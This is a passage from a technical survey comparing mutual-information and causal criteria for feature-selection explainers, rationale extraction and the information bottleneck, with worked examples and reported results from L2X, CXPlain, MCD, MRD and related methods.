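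Whether this is a mistake depends on the model. If the model can predict a from either copy, then breaking that prediction requires removing both. If it reads only the first copy of each feature, then a and b are the right explanation, with a causal strength of 3 bits, and conditional mutual information wrongly gives them zero.

### What the loss measures

This matters for images because their patches are far from independent, since a single pen stroke runs through several of them. Janzing and colleagues warn that conditional mutual information can fall far below causal strength when inputs are dependent.

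Results from Liang and colleagues suggest that I(X_S;Y|X_rest) is nearly zero for small parts of an image. They started with a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s. For each of nine explanation methods, they removed the 25 pixels out of 784 that the method had selected, then trained a new classifier to predict the original one's output from the remaining pixels. The new classifier was right at least 99.2% of the time for every method, which leaves at most 0.07 bits of uncertainty about the original output. If this is typical of small selections, they would all score nearly the same for an explainer that really maximised I(X_S;Y|X_rest).

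Panda and colleagues' explainer does have something to learn from, because its loss measures a different quantity. The conditional entropy calls for p(Y|X_rest), the average output over natural images that share the remaining patches. They substitute the classifier's output on the zero-filled image, which gives

E[−log f(Y|X_rest,0)] = H(Y|X_rest) + E[ D(p(Y|X_rest) ‖ f(Y|X_rest,0)) ].

The same decomposition gave L2X a lower bound on the quantity it maximises. Here the quantity to maximise is the entropy, and the cross-entropy on the left is an upper bound on it. Raising the cross-entropy does not guarantee that the entropy rises, because the increase may come entirely from the relative entropy.

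For example, suppose a classifier is always certain about complete images from two classes. One selection of features leaves enough of the image to determine the output, but when the selected features are set to zero, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of only 1%. The cross-entropy is then 6.6 bits, even though the true entropy is zero. Another selection removes all the information about the output, and the classifier gives each class a probability of 50%, so both quantities are 1 bit. Training therefore leads to the first selection, which has the higher cross-entropy.

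In one such case, Liang and colleagues took images of two types of clothing and removed the 64 pixels that one method had ranked highest. The classifier then kept its prediction for only 16.5% of the images, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A newly trained classifier still recovered the original prediction for 95.1%. The deletion had pushed the original classifier towards the opposite class but left most of the information in place.

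Their own training uses an adversary to try to avoid the problem. This second network learns to predict the output from the unselected features, while the explainer learns to make it fail. A perfect adversary would match p(Y|X_rest) and close the gap. In practice the information is hard to remove. After training on film reviews, when the ten selected words were removed from each review, the original model kept its prediction for 59.1% of them, compared with 80.0% for the next-best method. But a newly trained predictor still recovered 81.8% of the predictions, slightly less than the 82.6% for the best competitor.

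The loss makes more sense as a measure of the model's response. Adding the fixed term −H(Y|X) turns what Panda and colleagues maximise into

E[ D( f(·|X) ‖ f(·|X_rest,0) ) ],

the average relative entropy between the classifier's output before and after someone overwrites the selected patches with zeros. This is causal strength with zeros at the cut ends of the arrows instead of independent draws. It requires neither independent patches nor a bound. In the earlier example of a model that returns X₁ and ignores an identical X₂, overwriting tells the two inputs apart, which conditional mutual information cannot do. The shortcut that Panda and colleagues use to estimate a probability thus restores the causal distinction that their formula had lost.

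The remaining difficulty is the choice of zero as the replacement value. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, consider zeros valid "when the zero value has no special meaning", but in an image of a handwritten digit, zero means no ink. Erasing strokes on the left of an 8 can turn it into a 3. The blank space on the left of a 3 also distinguishes it from an 8, but setting blank patches to zero changes nothing, so the objective does not reward the explainer for selecting them. Replacement values drawn independently from other images, as in the original definition, would sometimes put ink there, but they would require several runs of the classifier for each image at every training step.

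### Encoding the prediction in the selection

L2X can also succeed by encoding the answer in the positions it selects. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, an explainer and predictor trained together, with a penalty on the number of features selected, can encode the class with at most one feature. To detect such encoding, they propose EVAL-X, a predictor trained on random subsets of features, like the one in REAL-X. Under EVAL-X, L2X's 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel fell to 11.4%, about chance for ten digits.

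Panda and colleagues' classifier stays fixed, so it can't learn a code either. But their explainer still sees the whole image before it selects anything, and its choice can reveal what the selected patches don't contain. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, prove that a selector avoids this leakage only if the probability of each selection depends on the selected values alone. They illustrate the problem with two independent fair bits whose sum is the label:

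| x₁ | x₂ | Label | What the selector shows | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | x₁ = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x₂ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 |

The selector shows at most one input bit, and a single input bit carries only 0.5 bits of information about the label. But the selector shows something different for every row, so anyone who knows how it chooses can determine the label exactly, which takes 1.5 bits of information.

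The last column, which isn't in the original example, shows why an objective based on the remainder can discourage such codes. The gaps in the remainder reveal the selection too, so a predictor trained on remainders would also recover the label every time, and the explainer would score zero. Liang and colleagues prove that their adversarial training encourages independence between the selection and the output, and their ablation on film reviews supports this. Without the adversary, a new predictor trained on the ten selected words reproduced 99.3% of the model's outputs. The model itself reproduced only 78.3% from the same words, and it kept its prediction for 97.6% of the reviews when those words were missing. The selection therefore encoded the model's output, even though the model barely needed the selected words. With the adversary, the model reproduced 98.5% of its outputs from the selected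 words and kept its prediction for 59.1% of the reviews without them.

Panda and colleagues' method lacks this protection. Its classifier is fixed and doesn't learn to interpret the pattern of missing features, so training neither rewards nor penalises encoding information in that pattern.

Codes are also difficult to detect afterwards. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a simple way to defeat EVAL-X by highlighting words that are statistically typical of the model's predicted label. Highlighting ten such words per film review gave an accuracy of 83.7%, high enough to pass, although the procedure used only the model's predictions. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, prove that EVAL-X and two other scores fail to rank explanations without codes above those with them. They developed STRIPE-X,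 a score that does, and used it to find encoding in explanations that large language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

SUWR, a method by Oosterhuis and colleagues, prevents leakage by design. It reveals features in rounds. Each decision uses only the values already revealed, and revealed features cannot be hidden again. The first choice must therefore follow the same probabilities for every input. This restriction would be hard to combine with comprehensiveness. Whether removing a patch breaks a prediction depends on whether the other patches contain the same evidence, so a selector usually needs the values of the patches it does not select.

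### Results against L2X

Panda and colleagues trained a classifier on two classes from each of three datasets: handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, t-shirts and shoes from Fashion-MNIST, and birds and trucks from CIFAR. They report post-hoc accuracy, which is the share of images for which the classifier gives the same answer when it sees only the selected patches, with the rest set to zero. They also report their version of average causal effect (ACE), which is the class probability from the selected patches minus the probability from equally many random patches. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

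| Images and selection | Accuracy, causal method | Accuracy, L2X | ACE, causal method | ACE, L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 patches | 0.953 ± 0.006 | 0.942 ± 0.008 | 0.351 ± 0.012 | 0.318 ± 0.003 |
| MNIST, 6 patches | 0.976 ± 0.004 | 0.970 ± 0.004 | 0.358 ± 0.009 | 0.341 ± 0.012 |
| MNIST, 8 patches | 0.985 ± 0.005 | 0.981 ± 0.003 | 0.353 ± 0.006 | 0.343 ± 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 patches | 0.910 ± 0.022 | 0.885 ± 0.026 | 0.177 ± 0.009 | 0.138 ± 0.027 |
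| Fashion-MNIST, 6 patches | 0.956 ± 0.014 | 0.963 ± 0.006 | 0.193 ± 0.016 | 0.173 ± 0.018 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 patches | 0.978 ± 0.005 | 0.970 ± 0.013 | 0.163 ± 0.007 | 0.142 ± 0.016 |
| CIFAR, 20% of pixels | 0.600 ± 0.060 | 0.510 ± 0.130 | 0.078 ± 0.055 | −0.017 ± 0.120 |
| CIFAR, 30% of pixels | 0.720 ± 0.050 | 0.600 ± 0.010 | 0.130 ± 0.048 | 0.080 ± 0.001 |
| CIFAR, 40% of pixels | 0.780 ± 0.030 | 0.660 ± 0.010 | 0.153 ± 0.028 | 0.101 ± 0.001 |

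The causal method has the higher mean everywhere except for accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with six patches, where L2X leads by 0.007. The accuracy differences on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are small and similar in size to the standard deviations, so L2X's lead and most of the causal method's leads are weak evidence that either method is better. The causal method's lead on CIFAR is clearer, at 12 points with both 30% and 40% of the pixels, but L2X was unusually weak there. Its accuracy with 20% of the pixels was close to guessing, and Grad-CAM, an older heat-map method, beat it at every size.

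Both measures score the selected part alone, so they measure sufficiency. The random patches in ACE don't change this, because at a given size they contribute the same expected probability for every method. The difference between two methods' ACEs is therefore the difference in class probability from their selected patches, a graded version of post-hoc accuracy.

Panda and colleagues trained their explainer for comprehensiveness but never report what happens to the prediction when the selected patches are removed. The method deserves credit for doing well on a criterion it wasn't trained for, but the comparison with L2X doesn't isolate the causal objective, because the two methods also train against different networks. L2X learns from its own predictor, while the causal method learns from the classifier that supplies the test scores, with missing patches set to zero in both training and testing.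 A version of L2X that maximised log f(y|X_S,0) on the classifier itself would have separated these two explanations for the causal method's lead. If this version had matched the causal method, the gain would have come from intervening on the model, regardless of which part of the input the intervention removes.

### Removing one feature or keeping several

CXPlain intervenes on the model's input in a similar way, but it removes one feature or patch at a time. For each training input, Schwab and Karlen run the model with and without feature i and record the increase in its error:

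Δ_i = L(y, f(x without i)) − L(y, f(x)).

CXPlain divides each Δ_i by the sum of Δ over all features and trains an explainer to predict the resulting shares from the input. This takes p + 1 runs of the model for each training input with p features, but no gradients, so it works for any model. Like Gem, CXPlain relies on Granger causality, which requires that the data include every relevant variable and that causes precede their effects. Schwab and Karlen point out that a deterministic model's inputs meet both conditions.

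If L is the usual cross-entropy loss, Δ_i is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of class y with the feature and without it. This is the term Panda and colleagues average, applied to a single feature, except that y here is the true label. The difference matters when the model is wrong. A feature that pushed the model towards the wrong class gets a negative Δ_i, because removing it reduces the loss, even though it may be the main cause of the output. Negative values also distort the shares obtained by dividing each Δ_i by their sum. For example, values of 0.5 and −0.3 would give shares of 2.5 and −1.5. Schwab and Karlen limit the causal claim to a feature's contribution to the model's predictive performance, and say that it implies nothing about causes in the real world.

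CXPlain was tested by removing the features it ranked highest, which measures comprehensiveness. On 100 images of 3s and 8s, it was about as good as DeepSHAP, the best competitor, and on 100 photographs of gorillas and zebras it was significantly better than LIME. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, deleting the 25 pixels CXPlain selected reduced the digit classifier's agreement with its original predictions to 64.8%, the lowest of the nine methods. The 16.5% for clothes also came from CXPlain. The method misses redundant features. If either of two features is enough for a prediction, removing one at a time has no effect, so both get a score of zero.

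Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, score whole sets of variables instead. They fix a set C at its observed values, draw the other inputs from their usual joint distribution and compute

score(C) = 1 − log P(Y=y|do(X_C)) / log P(Y=y).

The score for a set of input features C is log[P(y|do(X_C))/P(y)] divided by −log P(y), which is close to information flow for a single input. It is 1 if fixing the set guarantees the output, 0 if fixing it makes no difference, and negative if fixing it makes the output less likely. The score measures sufficiency because the intervention fixes the features in the set and randomises all the others.

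One example is a computer system that fails only when two independent components both fail. The first component fails 10% of the time and the second 80%, so the system fails 8% of the time. When both have failed, the first scores 0.91 and the second 0.09, since the rarer fault does more to explain the outage. If importance were measured by repairing one component at a time, the two would score equally, because either repair would restore the system. When both components work, each scores 1, because either one alone guarantees that the system works. If importance were measured by breaking one component at a time, both would score zero, because the system would keep working.

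ICECREAM searches sets of features directly instead of training an explainer. It scores each variable alone, then every pair, and so on until a score passes a threshold. Oesterle and colleagues applied it to a model that classifies loan applicants by 21 features and limited the search to sets of up to four, so it scored at most 7,546 sets per applicant. By comparison, there are about 450 million ways to choose eight of the 49 patches in a digit image. For one applicant whom the model considered high-risk, ICECREAM found that age group, housing and job status were enough, as the prediction stayed stable while the other 18 features varied at random. When features varied in ascending order of their Shapley values, the prediction stayed stable for only the first 16. Averaged over applicants, the two approaches were about equally stable, but Shapley values don't show how many features are enough.

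### Mutual information presented as causal

Iyer, Iyer and P (2025) also describe the explanations in *MI CAM* as causal, but their method produces them without intervening on anything. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, each showing where some pattern occurs. MI CAM enlarges every map to the size of the image, measures the mutual information between the map's values and the greyscale pixels at the same positions, and sums the maps, weighting each by its mutual information.

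This calculation doesn't use the model's output, so a map gets a high weight for resembling the picture, whether or not the prediction depends on it. Two classifiers that share their convolutional layers but make opposite predictions from them would get identical explanations. Iyer and colleagues regard this independence from the predicted class as an advantage because it avoids bias towards that class. However, it also means that the explanation can't show why the network predicted one class rather than another.

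They support the causal claim with what they call counterfactual analysis, in which they alter some pixels and check that the explanation's weights change. Altering pixels is an intervention, but the weights are the only outcome they examine, and almost any statistic of an image would pass this test. For example, an image's average brightness changes when its pixels do, but that isn't evidence about a classifier.

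Some other tests of MI CAM do intervene on the image and observe the classifier. Keeping only the pixels that MI CAM highlighted lowered the probability of the predicted class by 79.0% on average, compared with 86.9% for Score-CAM, the next best of six methods. MI CAM may therefore be somewhat better than its competitors at finding regions the network uses, but with a 79% loss, the highlighted pixels are still far from sufficient for the prediction.

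## What replaces mutual information when the explanation concerns the label?

The methods in the last three sections mostly explain an already trained classifier. In a self-explaining model, a selector picks out part of the input as the explanation, a predictor receives only that part, and the two networks learn together from the true labels. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced this design for text in 2016 as Rationalizing Neural Predictions (RNP). Its standard objective, the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, is to find the rationale X_S with the highest I(X_S;Y). This is the L2X formula, except that Y is now the label instead of a model's output. In practice, both networks minimise the predictor's cross-entropy, while two penalties keep the rationale short and its words adjacent.

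The predictor receives only the selected words, so it can't use any others. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a guarantee of faithfulness, which leaves only plausibility to improve. The guarantee applies only to the predictor, because the selector still reads the whole text and can encode the label in its choice of words. A more common criticism is that maximizing mutual information (MMI) may select words that accompany a label without being the reason for it, and several proposed replacements are meant to find the cause instead.

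### A cause, an effect and a correlate

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, illustrate the problem with beer reviews, whose writers also score the beer's smell and other qualities. A good smell score tends to come with praise for the smell, praise for the palate and a favourable overall verdict. In a simplified model, each of these is one bit:

- X₁, the comment on smell, is 1 half the time, and the label Y equals X₁ with probability 0.9;
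- X₂, the overall verdict, equals Y with probability 0.9;
- X₃, the comment on the palate, equals X₁ and X₂ when they agree and is a coin flip when they differ.

X₁ is a cause of the label Y, X₂ is an effect of it, and X₃ is neither, but each matches the label 90% of the time. X₃ matches whenever X₁ and X₂ both do, which has probability 0.81, and half the time when exactly one of them does, which has probability 0.18 and so adds 0.09. All three variables therefore have 0.53 bits of mutual information with Y, so MMI does not favor the cause.

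Chang and colleagues break the tie with a second environment, which is a set of data from a different source, such as another brand of beer. In their example, X₁ is now 1 in 60% of reviews and nothing else changes. The probability that Y = 1 given X₁ = 1 is still 0.9. Given X₂ = 1, however, it rises to 0.926, and given X₃ = 1 to 0.912, because positive labels have become more common. They therefore require the rationale to predict the label in the same way in every environment E:

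maximise I(X_S;Y) subject to I(Y;E|X_S) = 0.

INVRAT trains two predictors on the rationale, one of which also receives the environment as input. The difference between their losses estimates H(Y|X_S) − H(Y|X_S,E), which is I(Y;E|X_S). INVRAT keeps the mutual-information objective and adds a constraint by penalizing the selector for this difference.

The constraint can be weak. If the two environments are equally common, I(Y;E|X₂) is only about 0.0017 bits, and detecting a difference this small would take several thousand examples. The example also depends on the selector choosing a single bit. X₁ and X₂ together satisfy the constraint, since p(Y|X₁,X₂) doesn't depend on how common X₁ is, and they carry 0.74 bits about the label. A selector that could choose both bits would include X₂, the label's effect, unless the environments also differed in how the label influences X₂.

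Chang and colleagues' first experiment does include such a difference. They inserted a comma or a full stop at the start of the sentences in film reviews. The choice of mark agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% of the time in the test data. RNP selected the inserted marks in 78.2% of test reviews and predicted 72.3% of the labels correctly. INVRAT never selected them and predicted 87.1% of the labels correctly.

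On real beer reviews, Chang and colleagues compared the rationales with sentences that people had marked as relevant. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected words that people also marked) and recall (the share of marked words that were selected). With 20-word rationales, INVRAT scored 53.5 to RNP's 12.3 for appearance, 42.6 to 34.3 for aroma, and 48.0 to 21.6 for palate. These gains are large but don't confirm the causal argument, because the environments were created by sorting reviews according to how well the other scores predicted the target score. The method assumes that Y carries no information about the environment once X₁ is known, and sorting by the label may violate that assumption.

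### Minimum conditional dependence

Liu, Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid environments, which require prior knowledge about the misleading features. They start from a graph in which a beer's reputation influences the comments on both smell and taste, but only the smell comment influences the smell label. In such a graph the smell comment d-separates the label from everything else in the review, meaning that conditioning on it blocks every path between them. They prove that if the label affects nothing in the input, a selection d-separates the label from the remaining text exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the label. Their criterion, minimum conditional dependence (MCD), therefore looks for the selection that makes the label and the remaining text as independent as possible:

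minimise E[D(p(Y|X) ‖ p(Y|X_S))].

This average relative entropy is H(Y|X_S) − H(Y|X), which equals I(X_rest;Y|X_S). By the chain rule, it and I(X_S;Y) add up to I(X;Y), which depends only on the data. For any given subset size, the subset that minimises I(X_rest;Y|X_S) therefore also maximises I(X_S;Y), so MCD and MMI are the same criterion. This remains true when the selector chooses different words for each text, provided X_S includes their positions. Any improvement over MMI must come from how the networks estimate and optimise the criterion.

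The training does differ. MCD's predictor learns to predict the label from the full text as well as from the rationale. The selector then tries to make the prediction from the rationale match the prediction from the full text:

D(p̂(Y|X) ‖ p̂(Y|X_S)) = −Σ_y p̂(y|X) log p̂(y|X_S) − H(p̂(Y|X)),

where p̂ is the predictor's output. The selector can't change the last term. The rest is the usual cross-entropy with the predictor's full-text output in place of the label, so the selector's target is closer to L2X's than to RNP's.

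Training on full texts may also make it harder for the networks to agree on a code. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that spurious correlations can arise even in clean datasets, where trivial patterns are independent of the label. A selector that encodes the label creates such a correlation. The exact MCD criterion doesn't penalise this, since a perfect code reduces the conditional dependence to zero. But when Liu and colleagues pretrained a selector to signal the class by whether it chose the first word, RNP's F1 score fell to 8.8 at the strongest setting, while MCD reached 63.1. FR, which keeps MMI but makes the selector and predictor share an encoder, scored 51.0.

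### Maximum remaining discrepancy

In 2024, largely the same group proposed a criterion that does differ from MMI. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, look at the text that remains after removing the rationale. Maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD) chooses the rationale whose removal changes the prediction most:

maximise E[D(p(Y|X) ‖ p(Y|X_rest))] = I(X_S;Y|X_rest).

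Panda and colleagues' instance-wise method tries to maximise this quantity for a fixed classifier. In MRD, the predictor keeps training on texts with the rationale removed, so it can estimate p(Y|X_rest) better than a classifier trained only on complete inputs.

The criteria can be compared exactly on two examples, Chang and colleagues' model and one from the 2023 paper. In the second, reputation is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the smell and taste comments each match it 90% of the time, and the label matches the smell comment 90% of the time. The table also includes a part independent of everything else, and the table's last column gives the information flow from each part to the label.

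| Part selected | I(X_S;Y), for MMI (higher is better) | I(X_rest;Y\|X_S), for MCD (lower is better) | I(X_S;Y\|X_rest), for MRD (higher is better) | Information flow to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, cause | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| X₂, effect | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0 |
| X₃, correlate | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Smell comment, cause | 0.53 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Taste comment, correlate | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
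| Irrelevant text | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

MRD rules out the correlate in the first example but can't separate the cause from the effect. In the second example all three criteria already prefer the smell comment. Switching from taste to smell gains 0.33 bits under each of them, and this is no coincidence. For any two parts A and B that make up all the relevant input, the chain rule gives

I(A;Y) − I(B;Y) = I(A;Y|B) − I(B;Y|A).

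MRD's advantage is in the path of training rather than in the best solution. Under MMI, a selector that starts on irrelevant text gains 0.20 bits by moving to the misleading taste comment, and may get stuck there. Under MRD, it gains nothing from that move because the comment scores no higher than noise. Liu, Deng and colleagues make this argument themselves.

Redundant evidence has the opposite effect. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review that calls the food delicious and adds that the writer likes it very much. Either clause is nearly enough to predict the label, so under MMI, a selector that has found one gains almost nothing by adding the other. MRD rewards the selector only when it has found both. The 2025 paper drops information measures and makes no causal claim. It selects the words that give the encoder's representation the largest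 norm, on the grounds that a network responds weakly to features it hasn't learned to use.

Part of the original design's appeal was that the prediction was based only on the rationale. MRD also loses this property, because its training never runs the predictor on the rationale alone. Recovering it requires training another predictor on the extracted rationales.

### How much the scores improve

MCD's largest reported gain in F1 over the best earlier method is 13.7 points. Both MCD and MRD use the original beer reviews, in which scores for different qualities are strongly correlated. The table gives F1 scores for rationales of about 10% and 20% of the text. RNP appears twice because the two papers report very different scores for it.

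| Method | Appearance, 10% | Aroma, 10% | Palate, 10% | Appearance, 20% | Aroma, 20% | Palate, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP, in the 2023 paper | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| RNP, in the 2024 paper | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 | 73.5 | 67.7 | 47.0 |
| INVRAT | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 | 62.8 | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 | 82.3 | 72.8 | 50.5 |
| MRD | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 84.1 | 73.6 | 54.1 |

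Much of the apparent benefit of the causal criteria came from a weak baseline. The 2023 paper copied its scores for RNP, the plain MMI baseline, from earlier work. With the 2024 scores, MCD's lead over plain MMI shrinks from 40.3 points to 3.9 on appearance at 10%, and from 29.1 to 0.7 on palate. INVRAT, whose scores both papers copied, falls below plain MMI in every column.

A smaller benefit remains in the 2024 paper, which covers three qualities of beer and three of hotels, each at three rationale lengths, for 18 comparisons. On average, MCD beats RNP by 4.9 points and MRD beats it by 7.2. MRD has the best score in every comparison except hotel cleanliness at a rationale length of 10%, where an MMI method that injects noise into the rationale scored 37.6 to MRD's 36.6.

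MRD's three largest leads over RNP are in the only three comparisons where RNP's standard deviation over five runs exceeds 10 points. In those cases, some RNP runs probably settled on the wrong sentences. This fits the view that the new criteria mainly make training more reliable, which, by the chain rule, is the only kind of benefit MCD can have.

The network can affect the score more than the criterion does. On a version of the appearance data with weaker correlations, FR scored 82.8 and MCD 80.1 with small recurrent networks. With BERT, a pretrained language model, FR dropped to 29.8 while MCD rose to 87.1. Liu, Wang and colleagues caution that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to the training settings.

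### Does d-separation make the rationale causal?

In Chang and colleagues' example, no criterion based on one environment could identify the cause, because reversing the arrows from X₁ → Y → X₂ to X₂ → Y → X₁ leaves the joint distribution unchanged. An experiment could distinguish the two graphs. In the original graph, setting X₁ shifts the label's probability by 80 percentage points on average, while setting X₂ leaves the label at 50–50. MCD avoids the problem by assuming that the label affects nothing in the input, so it does not infer the direction of causation from the data.

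Liu, Wang and colleagues mention cases where this assumption fails, such as image datasets whose makers colour each picture according to its label. It also fails for Chang and colleagues' film reviews, where the choice of punctuation depended on the label. The punctuation helps predict the label even for someone who has read the review, so a criterion that penalises information left in the remaining text can favour selecting it.

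Even with the right graph, independence doesn't guarantee d-separation. If the rationale d-separates the label from the remaining text, the two are independent given the rationale, but they can also be independent for other reasons, and the networks can only measure independence. For example, if every taste comment exactly mirrored the smell comment, the label would be independent of the smell comment given the taste comment, and MCD would accept either comment as the rationale.

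A more basic doubt is whether the text in the beer data causes the label at all. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that annotators assign the smell label by reading the smell comment, but according to Chang and colleagues, the reviewers themselves supplied the scores. A reviewer probably bases both the comment and the score on the same impression of the beer's smell. Rewriting the comment afterwards wouldn't change the score, so no part of the text would cause it. In that case, a method whose selections overlap with the human annotations has found the sentences about smell, which is useful, but it hasn't found a cause of the label.

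Testing a causal claim about labels requires changing an input and collecting a new label. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) did something similar for videos in *CAUSAL-EVC*. They blacked out the supposed cause of an emotion and asked people to guess the emotion from the rest of the video.

### Editing the data instead of the objective

Counterfactual data augmentation keeps the MMI objective and tries to remove misleading correlations from the training data. Plyler and Chi (*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, 2025) first train an ordinary MMI selector that picks one sentence per review. They then replace that sentence with one selected from a review of the opposite class, reverse the label, and add the edited review to the data. The other sentences then occur with both labels, which makes them less informative about the label. A new selector trained on the enlarged dataset should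 make fewer mistakes, so they repeat the process until the selections stabilize.

Their analysis shows why an imperfect selector can still help. Let X₁ be the right sentence and X₂ a misleading one, which agree with the label 90% and 85% of the time. If the selector picks the wrong sentence with probability α, the augmented data have

p(Y|X₁) → (1−α)·p(Y|X₁) + α·p(Y),

p(Y|X₂) → α·p(Y|X₂) + (1−α)·p(Y).

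With α = 0.27, as in their simulation, agreement falls to 79% for X₁ and 59% for X₂. The mutual information falls from 0.53 to 0.26 bits for the right sentence, but from 0.39 to 0.03 bits for the misleading one, so the next selector has a much easier choice. Above a certain error rate, though, the same process amplifies mistakes, because each round removes more information from the right sentence and the selector converges on the wrong one.

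In experiments with three runs each, the precision of the sentences selected for the smell of beer rose from 56.0% with plain MMI to 77.8% after one round and 93.6% at convergence. For hotel location, it rose from 71.0% to 84.7% and then 88.0%. The evidence is weaker for appearance, which improved from 47.5% to 66.6% but with standard deviations of about 20 points, and for cleanliness, which barely changed.

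The edits are interventions on the text, but nobody observed how they affected the label. Plyler and Chi reverse the label because they assume the selected sentence determines it. The procedure therefore strengthens an initial judgement from MMI about what matters.

### Spurious subgraphs

Researchers face the same problem when they train graph neural networks to select a subgraph that predicts a label. A common test is the Spurious-Motif benchmark, described in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu et al., 2026). Each dataset has 18,000 graphs, and each graph joins a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The motif alone determines the label. In the training data, each motif occurs with its own type of base with probability b, which is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. In the test data, b is ⅓, so the base does not help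 predict the label.

If the three motifs are equally common, the motif carries 1.58 bits about the label. The base carries 0.09 bits at b = 0.5 and 1.02 bits at b = 0.9. The motif is therefore MMI's best solution even under the strongest bias, so failures on this benchmark again come from training.

Cai and colleagues keep the mutual-information objective. They take a trained selector that scores every edge, weaken the low-scoring edges, and run the selector again on the result. They prove that some optimal solution uses the same scores in every round, so repetition doesn't raise the maximum mutual information a selector can reach. Repetition still helps in practice. At b = 0.9, one version of their method gave a motif edge a higher score than a non-motif edge 80.5% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the same selector without repetition. DIR, which intervenes on the training distribution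 to find invariant subgraphs, scored 49.1%, about the same as guessing. Prediction accuracy in that setting stayed at 44% for three classes.

Spurious-Motif is relatively easy in one respect, because the base adds nothing once the motif is known. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) contrasts this with a second standard case, in which the spurious part still helps to predict the label after the causal part is known. Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, give an example where the label is the causal part plus noise, and the spurious part is the label plus noise. If the noise added to the causal part is much larger than the noise added to the label, the spurious part is more informative about the label than the causal part is. It then scores better under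 MMI and MCD and, by the identity for two parts, under MRD as well.

Halder and colleagues respond by dividing the information about the label more finely. For two parts A and B,

I(A;Y) = unique information in A + redundant information,

I(A;Y|B) = unique information in A + synergy,

where redundant information is available from either part and synergy only from both together. Their training objective rewards redundancy between the causal and spurious subgraphs, instead of all the information in the spurious one. This supplements mutual information with another property of the observed distribution, and the causal interpretation still depends on the assumed graph.

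## Can a causal measure replace mutual information when a description is compressed?

A rationale keeps some of the input's own features and discards the others. Compression is more flexible, because it can replace the whole input X with a new variable T that has fewer values. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, is the standard way to learn such a description. It looks for an encoder q(t|x), the probability of giving input x the description t, that minimises

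I(X;T) − β·I(Y;T).

The first term is the length of the description, and the second is how much information it keeps about Y. β sets how many bits of description one bit about Y is worth. For example, if X is a random number from 1 to 8 and Y depends only on whether X is odd, then recording only the parity takes 1 bit, compared with 3 for X itself, and loses no information about Y.

Because I(Y;T) measures association, a confounder can make the bottleneck keep variables that predict Y but don't affect it. In the earlier ice-cream shop example, a description with room for only one variable would keep the number of people in shorts and drop advertising, although getting more people to wear shorts would not increase sales.

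Simoes and colleagues used this example to demonstrate feature selection by causal information gain, which picks advertising regardless of the intervention frequencies. They calculated the gain for a fully specified model with two candidate features, so the example doesn't test whether the gain can be estimated well or whether the method works on real data.

### Intervening on a description

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, put the gain into the bottleneck's objective:

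I(X;T) − β·I_c(Y|do(T)).

This requires a meaning for do(T = t). T is only a label for a group of inputs, so the way to set it is to set X to some member of the group. Simoes and colleagues choose the member at random, with probabilities

p*(x|t) = q(t|x)p*(x) / Σ_x′ q(t|x′)p*(x′),

where p*(x) is a distribution over interventions on X, which they take to be uniform. If t stands for "exactly one of two switches is on", then do(T = t) turns on one switch or the other with equal probability. For a physical quantity such as temperature this would be too simple, because the effect on the particles can depend on how someone heats the room. T has no existence outside the encoder, so its designers are free to define what setting it means.

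The effect on Y is the average effect of the chosen inputs. If a set of observed variables Z satisfies the backdoor criterion for X and Y, the effect follows from observational data:

p(y|do(t)) = Σ_z p(z) Σ_x p(y|x,z) p*(x|t).

The method needs the joint distribution of X, Y and Z and the knowledge that Z is a valid adjustment set, but not the rest of the causal graph. Without confounding, Z can be empty.

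Causal information gain can be negative or miss an effect entirely, but this does not matter when compressing a description. The average of p(y|do(t)) over the values of T, weighted by how often the interventions produce each value, is Σ_x p*(x)p(y|do(x)) for every encoder. The entropy that the interventions add to Y is therefore constant, so maximising the gain is the same as maximising the information flow from T to Y.

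If p*(x) equals the natural frequencies p(x), the causal bottleneck is the plain bottleneck applied to the table p(x)p(y|do(x)) instead of p(x)p(y|x), with the same objective up to a constant.

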